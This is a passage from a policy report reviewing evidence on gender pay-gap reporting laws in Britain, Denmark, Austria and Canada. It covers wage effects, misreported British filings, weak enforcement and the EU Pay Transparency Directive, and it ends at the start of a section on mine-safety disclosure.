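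Firms could also have acted before their first report. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that employers whose average wages grew faster between 2015 and 2017 reported smaller gaps in 2018, as did employers that settled more employment claims in those years, mostly over unfair dismissal. The two researchers suggest that some firms raised pay or dismissed selected staff to improve their first figure. But they had no data on gaps from before the law, so these firms may have had smaller gaps all along. Blundell and colleagues found no sign of early action in men's or women's pay at employers near the threshold.

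Later reports don't show much progress either. The average employer reported a median gap of 12 percent in both 2017–18 and 2022–23, while the average mean gap fell from 14 to 13 percent. If every covered employer had cut its median gap by 19 percent and nothing else had changed, the average would have dropped to just under 10 percent. The gap might have widened without the law, but the lack of change is still a reason to doubt that the result near the threshold applies to all employers.

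Part of the discrepancy comes from what each figure measures. The 19 percent estimate follows the same people in the same firms, so it isn't affected by people joining or leaving, while a published gap covers everyone on the payroll. When Blundell and colleagues allowed for joiners and leavers, the estimated narrowing shrank from 3.0 points to 2.1 and was no longer statistically significant.

The Government Equalities Office's review was more favourable. It noted that 51 percent of employers had narrowed their median gap between 2017–18 and 2020–21, but random movement alone could produce a similar figure. A better sign is that half of the employers surveyed in 2019 were taking or planning action on their gap, up from 21 percent in 2017, although that survey had no comparison group either. The review also cited two wage studies that found cuts in the gap of 14 and 19 percent. Both used the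 same official survey and were later combined into the paper by Blundell and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm its findings.

### Women who left

An employer's gap can narrow because low-paid women leave. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Kemeny, Nathan and colleagues, draft, April 2026) tested whether more women left covered firms after the law. It compared firms with 200 to 300 staff, using the career histories of about 35,600 people from online profiles. After the law, women's likelihood of leaving a covered firm in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points relative to men's, a sizeable change given that about 16 percent of the women had left each year before.

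The extra departures were mainly among women who were not managers, worked in lower-paying occupations or were in industries with few union members. Women who stayed were no more likely to be promoted. Compared with men, women also became more likely to leave for a lower-paying occupation.

Women may have resigned when they learned how wide the gap was, or employers may have pushed out low-paid women to improve the figure. The second would be a form of gaming, much like moving junior jobs to a contractor. Kemeny and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the published gap could fall without making these women better off.

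The finding is still fragile. It loses statistical significance if the law's effects are assumed to start in 2018, when the first reports were due, instead of 2017. The sample of online profiles is also skewed, since 69 percent of people in it have degrees and only 36 percent are women, and the profiles do not record wages. The March 2026 abstract of an earlier draft by Kemeny and colleagues described the women leaving as mostly high-skilled, whereas the April abstract describes them as low-skilled. The effect in the April results is larger for low-skilled women, but the difference could be due to chance.

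Blundell and colleagues also found more women leaving covered firms, though that result did not hold in all their checks. Their wage data give little evidence that these departures were the main cause of the narrowing of the pay gap. If the gap had narrowed mainly because low-paid women left, the estimated narrowing should have been larger when the analysis included workers who joined or left, but it was smaller.

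### A narrower gap without a raise for women

Taken at face value, the main estimate means that a man on £15.94 an hour ended up with about 46 pence an hour less than he would otherwise have earned, while a woman on £13.36 gained about a penny. A couple who both worked for a covered firm would have been worse off. An employer with 125 such men working 36 hours a week would have saved more than £100,000 a year, while the Government Equalities Office puts the cost of reporting below £500.

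The bargaining model predicts this pattern. Whether the law succeeded depends on its aim. Near the threshold, it seems to have narrowed the gap, as the government intended, but there is no evidence that it raised women's pay. Some people will value greater equality even when it comes entirely from slower raises for men, but a report that a gap has "narrowed" should make clear whether women's pay rose or men's pay grew more slowly.

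The comparison could miss a benefit to women if covered firms raised women's pay and smaller firms matched the raises to keep their staff. Blundell and colleagues found that men's and women's pay followed similar paths in the smaller firms, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The suspension study is more encouraging because it found that the gap narrowed as women's share of the best-paid quarter of staff rose. That could reflect promotions, better recruitment or women staying longer, and the data cannot show which.

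Slower wage growth may not raise profits, since staff who resent the published gap or their smaller raises may work less hard. Evidence on company performance is mixed. *Gender Pay Disclosure and Firm Performance* (Pahula and Ambilichu, 2026) compared firms above and below the threshold between 2005 and 2023 and found that the law raised sales growth by 0.016 percentage points. For a firm with £1 million in sales, that is an extra £160 in sales a year, too little to matter. The increase was larger in firms led by women and in industries that employ many women. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no reliable link between an employer's pay gap and its profitability or later share returns.

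### Very large employers

The best evidence on wages comes from firms with 200 to 300 staff, and the Government Equalities Office warns that it may not apply to firms with more than 300 to 350. The method compares firms that must report with similar firms that are exempt, so it cannot be used for a supermarket chain or a bank, because every employer of that size must report.

A very large employer might respond more strongly, because newspapers are more likely to write about a household name, which should put it under more pressure. But it might also respond less, because it is more likely to have known its gap already and formal pay scales may leave its managers less room to hold back individual raises.

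The available results do not settle whether the effect of reporting varies with employer size. Raghunandan and Rajgopal saw no improvement in firms with 500 or more staff, but the period they studied was too short to show much. The placebo tests compared covered firms with one another at false thresholds from 300 staff upwards. Most of the estimates were consistent with a stronger response in larger firms, but none was statistically significant. Jones and colleagues found that reporting during the suspension had much the same effect in organisations with more than 5,000 staff as in smaller ones. Their result is the most direct evidence on very large employers, but it measures the effect of one more annual report on organisations that had already published two.

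## Pay reports that only staff could see

Denmark and Austria both required employers to report pay gaps to their staff but not to the public. The two laws were much alike, but the gap narrowed only in Denmark. The contrast helps show how much publicity matters, which is also a question for the AI laws because some of the reports they require are confidential.

### Denmark's pay statistics

During an election campaign in 2005, Denmark's governing party promised to make firms with more than 35 employees produce separate pay statistics for men and women. This surprised most observers because the same government had stalled a similar proposal years earlier. Parliament passed the law in June 2006, and it took effect in January 2007.

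An employer with at least 35 staff must calculate men's and women's pay each year for any occupation in which it employs at least ten of each. It gives the figures to employee representatives but does not have to publish them. The employer can choose its own measure of pay if it explains the choice. It can also replace the statistics with an internal report on equal pay that includes an action plan.

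*Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) found that the law narrowed the gap by 2 percentage points, or 13 percent, mainly by slowing the growth of men's pay. The study used difference-in-differences to compare firms with 35 to 50 staff to firms with 20 to 34 between 2003 and 2008. Like the main British estimate, this one follows the same people in the same firms.

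A firm with 45 staff may still differ from one with 25 in ways that affect pay. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore added a difference-in-discontinuities design, which measures how far pay jumps at exactly 35 employees and whether that jump changed after the law. Pay might already have jumped there, because since 1986 Danish firms above that size have needed a works council, where staff and managers discuss workplace issues. If men earned 2 percent more just above the threshold before the law and 1 percent more afterwards, the estimated effect would be a 1 percent fall in men's pay.

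| Effect of the Danish law | Firms with 35–50 staff against 20–34 | Change in the jump at 35 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Men's pay | −1.7% | −1.1% |
| Women's pay | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| Average wage per employee | −2.8% | −0.8% |
| Sales per employee | −2.7% | −0.2% |

Men's pay grew more slowly in both comparisons, and the small rises in women's pay could be due to chance. When the economists tried false thresholds between 15 and 100 employees, the average effect was close to zero.

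The 13 percent reduction is a share of the "unexplained" gap of 15.4 percent, which remains after allowing for differences in occupation, education, experience and similar factors. As a share of the full gap of 18.7 percent, the reduction is about 10 percent. Both men and women in covered firms also worked fewer hours after the law. The gap in hourly pay, the measure the British study used, narrowed by 1.3 percentage points.

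Men's pay had already fallen 0.9 percent behind in 2006, before the law took effect. Staff had not yet seen any statistics to respond to, so managers probably acted in advance. They may have wanted to avoid complaints, or expected tougher laws to follow.

Danish women gained in some ways that British women apparently did not. Their chance of promotion in a given year rose by about one percentage point, and covered firms hired more women. Bennedsen and colleagues found no sign that firms were gaming the figures by hiring highly paid women or getting rid of highly paid men.

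### Lower wages without higher profits

Profits did not change, even though slower raises should have saved employers money. Covered firms paid average wages of about $51,000 and earned a profit of about $6,000 per employee, so saving 2.8 percent on wages should have raised profits by more than a fifth. The margin of error on the profit estimate is only about 8 percent, so a rise that large would have been detectable.

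The evidence that pay reporting made staff less productive is weak. Sales per employee fell by 2.7 percent in the first comparison, which could be a sign of resentment among staff and could explain where the money saved on wages went. But the fall almost disappears in the comparison at exactly 35 employees. The wage saving is also much smaller there, worth about 7 percent of profits, and a profit increase of that size could easily go undetected.

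### Austria's secret reports

Austria passed its law in 2011 to narrow the gender pay gap by raising women's pay. The law first covered firms with more than 1,000 employees, then those with more than 500 in 2012, 250 in 2013 and 150 in 2014. By then about half of all employees worked for a covered firm.

Every second year, these firms must report how many men and women they employ in each job group and the average or median pay of each sex. The groups come from collective agreements between unions and employers, so a firm cannot choose its own. The agreement for wholesale and retail, for example, has eight occupational categories and nine bands for length of service. Managers are left out.

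The firm gives its report to the works council or, if there isn't one, displays it in a common room. Staff can discuss the figures with colleagues, unions and legal advisers, but anyone who passes them to other outsiders can be fined up to €360.

Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023), in *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, used social security records covering 1.2 million workers. They compared firms with 150 to 225 staff, which had to report from 2014, with firms with 75 to 149 staff. Women's pay hardly changed, and men's rose by a statistically insignificant 0.25 percent.

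This study did not find an effect, and it had enough data to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that the law narrowed the gap by more than 0.4 percentage points. The Danish estimate of 2 points is five times that limit.

The result also held for long-serving staff, who would have had more time to use the reports, and for larger firms. Pay within firms did not become more equal either. Gulyas and colleagues found no sign that the law had raised low salaries and held back high ones, which could have happened without changing the average.

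The records contain daily pay but not hours worked. They also cut off earnings above the ceiling for social security contributions, so the main analysis excludes the highest-paid 6 percent and could miss a change in that group. This exclusion is unlikely to explain the contrast with Denmark, because the gap there narrowed most clearly among low and middle earners.

### New hires and the share of women

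Böheim and Gust (2021), in *The Austrian Pay Transparency Law and the Gender Wage Gap*, studied the same law with a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above a threshold with firms just below it. They focused on the 1,000-employee threshold because the law gave firms of that size the least warning. They too found no significant effect on the overall pay gap.

The Austrian evidence adds less support than it seems to, because an effect as large as Denmark's could have gone undetected. Few Austrian firms have about 1,000 employees, so the margin of error at that threshold is roughly 10 percentage points, about half of the pay gap. At 150 employees, where there are many more firms, the margin is still nearly 4 points.

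The study also found that newly hired women earned €18 to €20 a day more in firms just above 1,000 staff than in firms just below, but €15 to €19 a day less just above the 150-employee threshold. These differences are very large, given that the median woman in such firms earned €70 to €80 a day, and it is hard to see why the same law would have opposite effects.

Women's share of the workforce was also 15 to 17 percentage points lower in firms just above 1,000 staff. Böheim and Gust suggest that these firms cut how many women they employed because women had become more expensive. However, a firm could hardly replace that much of its workforce in the law's first year, and the comparison does not show whether the two groups of firms differed before the law. Women's share was not significantly lower just above any of the lower thresholds.

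Chance could plausibly explain all three results. The study's main tables cover nine outcomes at four thresholds, or 36 comparisons. If the law had no effect, we would still expect three or four of these to appear significant at the 10 percent level. The results for new hires at 1,000 staff and for women's share are significant only at that level. The findings are worth testing elsewhere, but they are not good evidence that pay reporting helps or harms women looking for work.

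### Whether secrecy explains the failure

A popular explanation for Austria's result is that its pay reports were secret, and Gulyas and colleagues think publishing them might have worked better. Public reports could have helped women find employers that pay well, whereas the secret ones only reached people who already worked at the firm. This could matter a lot, because men tend to work for better-paying firms, which accounts for about 10 percentage points of Austria's unadjusted gender pay gap. Newspapers could also have named the worst employers, as they do in Britain.

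Denmark is a problem for this explanation because its employers did not have to publish anything either. Gulyas and colleagues concede this in a footnote, where they describe the Danish and Austrian laws as similar and the Austrian one as, if anything, stricter.

The argument about job searches is also weak because the estimates for Austria, Denmark and Britain all exclude the gains a woman makes by moving to a better-paying employer. Public reports might help women make such moves, but this cannot directly explain why the British estimate shows a narrower gap and the Austrian one does not. Better offers elsewhere could have narrowed the British gap indirectly by helping women bargain with their current employer, but then women's pay should have risen in Britain, and it did not.

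A more limited version of the explanation is still possible. Danish reports were internal, but Bennedsen and colleagues note that some outsiders learned of the figures. Austrian staff could be fined for telling outsiders. Denmark therefore shows that a law can work without requiring publication, but not that one can work when employees must keep the figures secret.

### Other explanations for Austria

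Gulyas and colleagues also suggest that the reports may have revealed differences too small to argue about. Earlier research put Austria's pay gap at 7.2 percent after adjusting for occupation and other characteristics, and the gap between men and women doing the same job in the same firm is probably smaller. The unexplained gap in the Danish firms was about twice the Austrian figure, though the two were calculated differently. Denmark's law also seems to have had more effect in firms that started with wider gaps.

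The share of workers leaving covered firms each year fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 9 percent, with similar falls for men and women. This counts against another possibility, that staff saw unfair differences but lacked the bargaining power to change them, because more of them should then have left in frustration. Gulyas and colleagues suggest that the reports may have reassured people who had suspected worse, but this is speculative because the records don't directly measure job satisfaction.

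Bargaining power also cannot be the full explanation, because employers in Denmark and Britain seem to have narrowed the gender pay gap by giving men smaller raises. It is unclear why Austrian employers did not do the same. If their staff already had a good idea of what colleagues earned, the reports would have given neither staff nor employers much reason to change their behaviour.

Surveys found that nearly all firms produced their reports, which counts against the simpler explanation of poor compliance. In one survey, 71 percent of the works councils that responded found the reports informative. But these surveys were not representative, and the works councils that responded were probably more interested in pay reports than most. Böheim and Gust cite a government assessment suggesting that the reports attracted little attention among ordinary employees.

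The two Austrian studies disagree about whether the law was strict. Gulyas and colleagues call it stricter than similar laws because it requires detailed figures. Böheim and Gust call it weak because nobody systematically monitors firms. A court can penalise an employer that refuses to report, but Böheim and Gust knew of no case where a court had done so.

Both descriptions are fair, but Denmark's enforcement looks no better. Anyone can report a Danish employer to the police, yet Bennedsen and colleagues knew of no firm that had been fined. Many Danish firms ignored the details of the law. Among those that reported through the largest employers' association, 35 percent did not meet the requirement of ten men and ten women in one occupation. One respondent to a government survey described combining departments to make the groups large enough. Weak enforcement may have limited the effect in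 both countries, but it does not easily explain why only one law worked.

### Named salaries in Canada

Canadian provinces have gone much further than Britain by disclosing the salaries of named individuals. In 1996 British Columbia, Manitoba and Ontario gave the public access to the salaries of public employees, including university staff, who earned above a set amount. The threshold was $100,000 in Ontario and $50,000 in the other two provinces. Three more provinces followed between 2012 and 2016. None of these laws was specifically about women's pay.

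*Pay Transparency and the Gender Gap* (Baker, Halberstam and colleagues, 2023) covers about 50,000 academics between 1989 and 2018. It compares academics who had a close colleague above the salary threshold with others in the same province who did not. This separates the effect of disclosure from anything that affected the whole province, such as a cut in university funding.

Disclosure narrowed the gap by 1.2 to 2 percentage points. The gap was only about 6 percent when the first laws took effect, so it shrank by 20 to 30 percent. Disclosure can therefore work where the initial gap is small, which weakens one of the explanations for the Austrian result. Within Canada, the gap narrowed by about 2 points in departments where it had been small and hardly at all where it had been large.

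Slower growth in men's pay again contributed, but some women also received raises. Several universities reviewed their salaries and gave every female academic a raise, or set aside money for people who were underpaid. All the reviews that Baker and colleagues knew of took place after the province passed its law, but they had no direct evidence that disclosure prompted the reviews.

Unions may have helped, perhaps by giving staff a formal way to complain. The gap narrowed by 2.8 points at unionised universities and by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points elsewhere. But the difference almost vanished when the economists compared academics only with colleagues of the same rank.

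Canada also provides a more direct test of easy public access. Lyons and Zhang (2023), in *Salary transparency and gender pay inequality*, studied Ontario, which put its salaries in a searchable online database. The gender pay gap narrowed mainly at the most prominent universities, which had most reason to expect scrutiny. They found no narrowing in another province without such a database, according to the Strategic Management Society's summary of the research, *Salary transparency with low monitoring costs helps close the gender pay gap*. They also did not find that women used the figures to negotiate higher pay.

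This is better evidence for publicity than the contrast between Britain and Austria, because it compares the same kind of employer within one country. But it depends on two provinces that may have differed in other ways. Baker and colleagues found that most of their estimates for individual provinces pointed towards a narrower gap, although Ontario dominates their overall result. They also called the similarity between their findings and Denmark's "perhaps surprising", since Danish reports do not identify anyone.

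### Comparing the four countries

| Country | Audience | Detail required | Penalty for not reporting | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Public | Averages for the whole firm, bonuses and pay quarters | Regulator can take action | −3.0 points near the threshold |
| Denmark | Staff | Pay by occupation, or a report with an action plan | Fine, but none known | −2 points |
| Austria | Staff, who must keep it secret | Pay by job group | Court penalty, but none known | None found; at most −0.4 points |
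| Canada (universities) | Public | Names and salaries above a threshold | Set by each province | −1.2 to −2.0 points |

No single column in the table explains the results. Public disclosure worked in Britain and Canada, but so did internal reporting in Denmark. Britain requires the least detail and has the largest estimated effect, while Austria requires a lot of detail and has no measurable effect. None of these laws punishes an employer for a wide pay gap, so the table cannot show what such a penalty would do.

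Austria is the only failure among the four countries, so anything unique to it fits the pattern perfectly. It is the only one where employers report every second year instead of annually, the only one where staff can be fined for passing on the report, and the only one that is landlocked. The table supports all three explanations equally well, although only the first two could plausibly matter.

The size of the estimates is no better guide, because Britain's, though larger than Denmark's, is so imprecise that the true British effect could easily be smaller. The studies also cover different employers. The Danish firms had 35 to 50 staff, the Austrian firms in the main comparison had 75 to 225, and the British firms had 200 to 300, while the Canadian employers were all universities. A manager with 40 staff may know everyone whose pay is in the report, which could make the figures harder to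 ignore than in a firm of 200.

Comparing more countries would help only if their laws combined features in enough different ways to separate the effect of making reports public from the effects of detail, enforcement and firm size. A cleaner test would compare similar firms in one country, some publishing their pay figures and others giving the same figures only to staff.

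## False figures and weak enforcement in British filings

Publishing pay gaps can put useful pressure on employers only if the figures are roughly true. In Britain, a director or senior officer of a private employer must sign a statement that the figures are accurate, but the law does not require an outside audit. Supporters of the law expected employers to report honestly to avoid reputational damage and legal consequences.

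Blundell and colleagues used survey data for their main estimate of the law's effect on wages, so false filings do not affect it. False filings can still mislead job applicants, journalists and researchers who compare the published gaps.

### Filings that cannot be true

An outsider can catch some false filings without seeing the payroll. Every filing describes the same workforce in two ways, through the median gender pay gap and through the share of women in each pay quarter, and sometimes the two contradict each other. Bailey, Glaeser and colleagues used this check in *Misreporting of Mandatory ESG Disclosures* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance).

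Suppose an employer has 400 staff, with 100 in each pay quarter:

| Pay quarter | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90 | 10 |
| Second | 90 | 10 |
| Third | 10 | 90 |
| Highest | 10 | 90 |

There are 200 women, so the median woman is about the hundredth from the bottom. The lowest quarter contains only 90 women, so she is in the second quarter. The bottom half contains only 20 men, so the median man is in the third quarter and must earn at least as much as she does. If the employer reports that its median woman earns 5 percent more than its median man, at least one of its figures is wrong.

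Bailey and colleagues ran this test on filings for 2017 to 2020, dating each by the April when the employer counted its staff. Between 4.3 and 5.1 percent failed each year, including 452 filings for 2017 and 554 for 2018, and employers did not get better with practice. Even for 2019, when the government had suspended enforcement and employers could skip the report, 4.4 percent of those that filed sent in impossible figures.

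The test catches only errors that show the wrong sex as higher paid. If the employer in the example had a true median gap of 40 percent and reported 4 percent, it would pass. The test can also give a wrong result when the top and bottom halves of a workforce are almost identical, because percentages are rounded and staff do not always divide evenly into quarters.

### Too many perfect scores

The same study looked for figures that are possible but suspiciously neat. A mean gap of exactly 0.0 percent is hard to achieve because it depends on everyone's pay, and a single resignation can shift it. Honest employers that aim for equality should therefore report gaps near zero, but exactly zero no more often than other values close to it.

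Many employers round their figures, which makes every whole number more common than it would otherwise be. Bailey and colleagues therefore compared zero only with other whole numbers. They counted the employers reporting each whole-number gap from −10 to 10 percent, fitted a smooth curve to the counts, and used the curve to estimate how many employers would be expected to report zero.

| Year | Employers reporting a mean gap of exactly zero | Number expected from the curve |
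|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 74 | 39 |
| 2018 | 88 | 46 |
| 2019 | 52 | 25 |
| 2020 | 123 | 38 |

About half of the zeros reported in the first three years were in excess of the number expected, as were more than two-thirds of those in 2020. The pandemic may partly explain the 2020 figure. Hourly figures exclude staff on reduced pay because of leave, so an employer that had furloughed nearly everyone in April 2020 had few wages to compare and may have entered zeros.

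The pay quarters show a similar excess. For 2017, 112 employers reported that women made up exactly 50.0 percent of their lowest-paid quarter, but the curve predicted only 61 employers would.

About 8 percent of filings report a median gap of zero, which is less suspicious. If an employer pays many people the same rate, the median man and the median woman can easily both earn it. But in the 400-person example, a median gap of zero would require at least 160 people in the middle of the pay ranking to earn exactly the same amount.

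The surplus zeros number only a few dozen among more than 10,000 filings, but the method cannot detect an employer that changed its gap from 15 percent to 9 percent. The published version of *Misreporting of Mandatory ESG Disclosures* estimates total misreporting to be much higher, at 12 to 15 percent of employers in 2017 and 8 to 11 percent in later years. The 2017 figure is close to the statistician Nigel Marriott's estimate, cited in LSE Business Review's *UK gender pay gap reporting*, that up to 17 percent of first-round reports contained errors. The apparent improvement after 2017 is harder to reconcile with the earlier draft, in which the number of impossible filings did not fall.

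### Mistakes or deception

Some employers were plainly confused. Blundell and colleagues note that in the first two years, some entered the difference between men's and women's bonuses as an amount instead of a percentage. By late 2021 the regulator had opened only one investigation into inaccurate figures. The employer concerned had reported that women made up exactly half of every pay quarter and earned nothing. This was presumably a mistake, because an employer trying to deceive the public would have reported more flattering figures.

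Bailey and colleagues still think some employers misreported on purpose. Among impossible filings, 28 to 36 percent showed the median woman earning more than the median man, compared with 13 to 15 percent of all filings with a non-zero median gap. They argue that careless errors should have produced similar proportions, so the higher share of flattering figures among impossible filings suggests intent.

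This argument is weaker than it looks, because the most obvious careless errors would not produce similar proportions. Roughly 85 percent of non-zero gaps favour men, so an employer that gets the sign wrong will usually turn a gap in men's favour into one in women's favour. An employer that enters its pay quarters in reverse order will usually still report a gap in men's favour. If a fifth of the impossible filings came from the first mistake and the rest from the second, about 29 percent would show women ahead even if no employer had lied. Bailey and colleagues also acknowledge that it would be odd for a dishonest employer to falsify its median but report pay quarters that contradict it.

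Corrections provide somewhat better evidence. Employers can change old figures on the government site, and Bailey and colleagues found these changes by comparing downloads from different years. By April 2022, about 5 percent of the 2017 filings they could track had changed, as had 1.5 percent of the 2018 filings. Employers were more likely to correct impossible filings than ordinary ones when the impossible filings showed men ahead, but not when they showed women ahead. A dishonest employer would behave this way, but so would an honest one that was pleased with its result and saw no reason to check it.

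Outside pressure does not seem to have prompted many corrections. Employers made 29 percent of the 2017 corrections, and 46 percent of the 2018 ones, on the day they filed the following year's report. They probably found the mistake while preparing the new figures, or waited for a moment when nobody would notice. Impossible filings were only 2.3 percentage points more likely than others to be corrected, which implies more than nine in ten stayed on the site unchanged.

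The two warning signs also tended to come from different kinds of employer. Employers that filed late were almost twice as likely to submit impossible figures but hardly more likely to submit perfect ones, so impossible filings look more like carelessness. Perfect figures were more common among companies with a recent scandal. The data company Refinitiv scores firms on controversies over matters such as pollution or treatment of staff, and those with a poor score were 1.8 percentage points more likely to report a mean gap of zero or a pay quarter that was exactly half women. Fewer than 5 percent of all filings contained such a figure, so the difference is sizeable.

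Near-perfect figures, such as a gap of 0.6 percent, did not become more common among companies in trouble, though they should also have done so if those companies had improved their treatment of women. Companies whose scandal came after the report were no more likely to file perfect figures. These results make a reasonable case that some employers invented their zeros, but they don't show which ones, and the study does not claim that scandals cause misreporting.

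The benefit to an employer of reporting a false zero is less clear. Companies that reported a median gap of exactly zero later received Refinitiv social scores about two points higher on a 100-point scale, but the estimate is imprecise and the difference could be due to chance.

Smaller employers misreported more often, while profitability and a stock-market listing made no detectable difference. Employers that linked their filing to a fuller discussion of their pay gap misreported less, perhaps because writing the discussion exposed mistakes. The published version also found less misreporting among employers whose pay-gap report had been covered in an article, and among those that had an ESG audit or used one of the four largest accountancy firms as their financial auditor.

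These results don't prove that audits make filings more accurate, because employers choose their auditors, and those that hire expensive ones may be more careful about everything. The result for ESG audits is also less settled than the others. In the 2022 draft, these audits were associated with fewer impossible filings but no fewer perfect ones, a pattern consistent with auditors catching arithmetic mistakes but missing lies.

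### Better figures without false ones

Employers can also improve their figures, or attract less attention to them, without filing anything untrue.

Law and accountancy firms have the simplest way to understate their gender pay gap, because the rules exclude partners, who own a share of the firm and take profits instead of a salary. Partners count towards the 250-person reporting threshold, according to Blundell and colleagues, but firms should leave them out when they calculate the gap. Suppose a law firm employs 150 men and 150 women, and both groups average £30 an hour. It also has 40 partners, 30 of them men, who take the equivalent of £150 an hour. The firm correctly reports a mean gap of zero. With partners included, men would average £50 and women £37.50, a gap of 25 percent. Checking the figure for accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the firm followed the legal definition.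 Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a second figure that includes partners.

A company can also narrow its reported pay gap by contracting out low-paid jobs held by women. Agency workers count as employees under the British rules, but a cleaner who works for an outside cleaning company appears in that company's figures, if it is large enough to report. Companies contract out cleaning for many other reasons, and readers cannot tell the motive from the filings.

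Late filing can help an employer avoid attention. Blundell and colleagues found that most employers file in the last month before the deadline, and that online searches for "gender pay gap" jump at about the same time. Newspapers also publish their lists of the worst employers then, so an employer that files in June may not appear on them. About 5 percent of the filings that Bailey and colleagues studied were late, but the high rate of impossible figures among them suggests that disorganisation was a more common reason than a wish to avoid attention.

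The most drastic option is to avoid reporting by staying below 250 staff. A firm could stop hiring at 249, or a group could split a company of 400 people into two of 200, since each company in a group reports separately. If many firms were holding down their size, there would be unusually many firms just below the threshold and unusually few just above it.

Blundell and colleagues looked for this pattern in a register covering almost 99 percent of British businesses. They ran a McCrary test, which checks whether the number of firms jumps at a cutoff, for each year from 2016 to 2021 and found no significant jump at 250 staff. This is good evidence against widespread avoidance. The result makes sense because turning away useful staff would cost a firm far more than filing a report.

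The test would miss some avoidance. The register's headcount is often a year out of date and differs from the legal count, which includes partners and agency workers on a particular day in April. Both problems would make a small excess of companies just below the threshold harder to see. The test would also miss a company that split into two halves of 200, because both would be too far below the threshold. Still, of all these methods, avoiding the threshold has the least evidence behind it, even though critics of size thresholds might expect it first.

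### Warnings without fines

For years the Equality and Human Rights Commission concentrated on whether employers had filed at all. Of the 51 enforcement actions on its website in June 2021, 50 were for late reporting.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) used a freedom of information request to find out what happened after the 2023, 2024 and 2025 deadlines:

| Deadline | Warnings for not reporting | Letters about accuracy |
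|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 652 | Not given |
| 2024 | 609 | 30 |
| 2025 | 625 | 42 |

Over the three years, the Commission opened no formal investigations, obtained no court orders and imposed no fines. As of March 2026, an employer that ignored the deadline could expect little more than a warning.

The Commission has begun to examine the figures themselves more closely. Varney (2025), who leads its enforcement of the pay-gap rules, wrote in *Tackling suspect gender pay gap data* that false data may be malicious or a mistake, and that the Commission contacts organisations whose figures look suspect. Lewis Silkin's contacts said that the Commission checks for large swings from one year to the next, medians that contradict the pay quarters, and figures that seem too perfect. The last two checks are essentially the tests that Bailey and colleagues used.

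A computer can run such tests on every filing in seconds, but acting on the results takes staff. About 11,000 employers now report, and if impossible filings are still as common as they were in 2020, there should be more than 500 a year. Even if all 42 of the Commission's letters were about such filings, they would cover fewer than one in ten. It would be simpler for the government's website to reject contradictory figures when an employer enters them. This would catch honest mistakes at once, but dishonest employers would learn to make their false figures consistent.

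It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine anyone. Varney refers to its "formal enforcement powers", and Blundell and colleagues describe unlimited fines for employers that fail to publish. Bailey and colleagues write that the Commission asks a court to order an employer to comply, and that the employer faces a fine only if it disobeys.

Lewis Silkin doubts that even this route is secure. The firm argues that the Commission has power to enforce the Equality Act, but that the reporting duty is in separate 2017 regulations, which do not explicitly extend that power. A court is unlikely to settle the question soon, because publishing the six required figures costs an employer much less than fighting a test case. The firm suggests that this doubt, along with a lack of money and staff, may explain why the Commission has been so gentle.

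Gentle enforcement has been enough to make nearly all employers file, and many stopped when the government suspended enforcement. Anyone can see that a report is missing, so a warning letter and the threat of embarrassment work quite well, but they work badly against false figures because the employer can reasonably expect that nobody will notice.

### When a figure triggers a duty

The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers require British employers with at least 250 staff to publish a plan for narrowing their gender pay gap, in addition to the figures they already report. The government intends to make these plans compulsory in spring 2027 but must first make the regulations. Its timetable, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), was updated in October with information on the 2027 measures.

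An employer writing a plan would have to consider what causes its pay gap, even if the gap were the same ten years later. That makes accuracy more important, and Varney advises employers to get their data right before their plans depend on it. An employer that had entered its pay quarters in reverse order might conclude that women dominate its best-paid jobs and write a plan for the wrong problem.

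The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, goes further. Employers with at least 100 staff will have to report their pay gap both across the whole firm and within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. The category figures will measure unequal pay much more closely than the British figure does. The first reports, from employers with 150 or more staff, are due in June 2027.

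If men's and women's average pay in any category differs by at least 5 percent, the employer must justify the difference on objective grounds or remedy it within six months. An employer that does neither must carry out a joint pay assessment, examining the causes with staff representatives and agreeing how to fix them.

Most employers are still waiting for the national laws that will put the EU's pay transparency directive into effect. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to adopt them, according to Human Resources Online's *The EU Pay Transparency Directive*. More than three months later, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so in full, Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) reported. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted parts of the directive, and another 13 countries were working on bills.

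The 5 percent trigger gives employers a new reason to manipulate their figures. Suppose a firm has two categories of staff, each with 50 men and 50 women. In the first, men average £25 an hour and women £23, a gap of 8 percent. In the second, everyone averages £25. If the firm merges the two categories, men average £25 and women £24, and the gap falls to 4 percent, below the trigger.

The directive forbids arbitrary categories. It also requires managers to consult staff representatives before confirming that the figures are accurate, and gives the representatives access to the methods behind them. British law has no equivalent check. Staff representatives are well placed to notice when two unrelated jobs share a category, but many firms have no representatives, and those that exist may lack the training to challenge a pay calculation. Once the reports arrive, regulators could look for an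 excess of gaps just under 5 percent, as Bailey and colleagues looked for an excess of zeros.

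## Natural experiments on disclosing hazards

Researchers who study pay reporting can use wage surveys, which measure much the same thing as the reports, but danger is harder to measure. A report on a mine or a hospital usually counts violations, injuries or deaths, and the count can fall because the place became safer or because someone changed which cases it included. The most useful studies therefore measure harm that the published figure leaves out, for instance among patients who never had the operation that a report card covers. In several of these studies, government inspectors produced the data, so the firm had no figures of its own to falsify.

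### Making public records harder to ignore

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires listed companies to include mine-safety violations in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Crowell & Moring's *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014). The violations that federal inspectors found in American mines were already public before the law passed, but few investors are likely to have looked for them. Any effect on safety should therefore come from putting public information where more people would see it.

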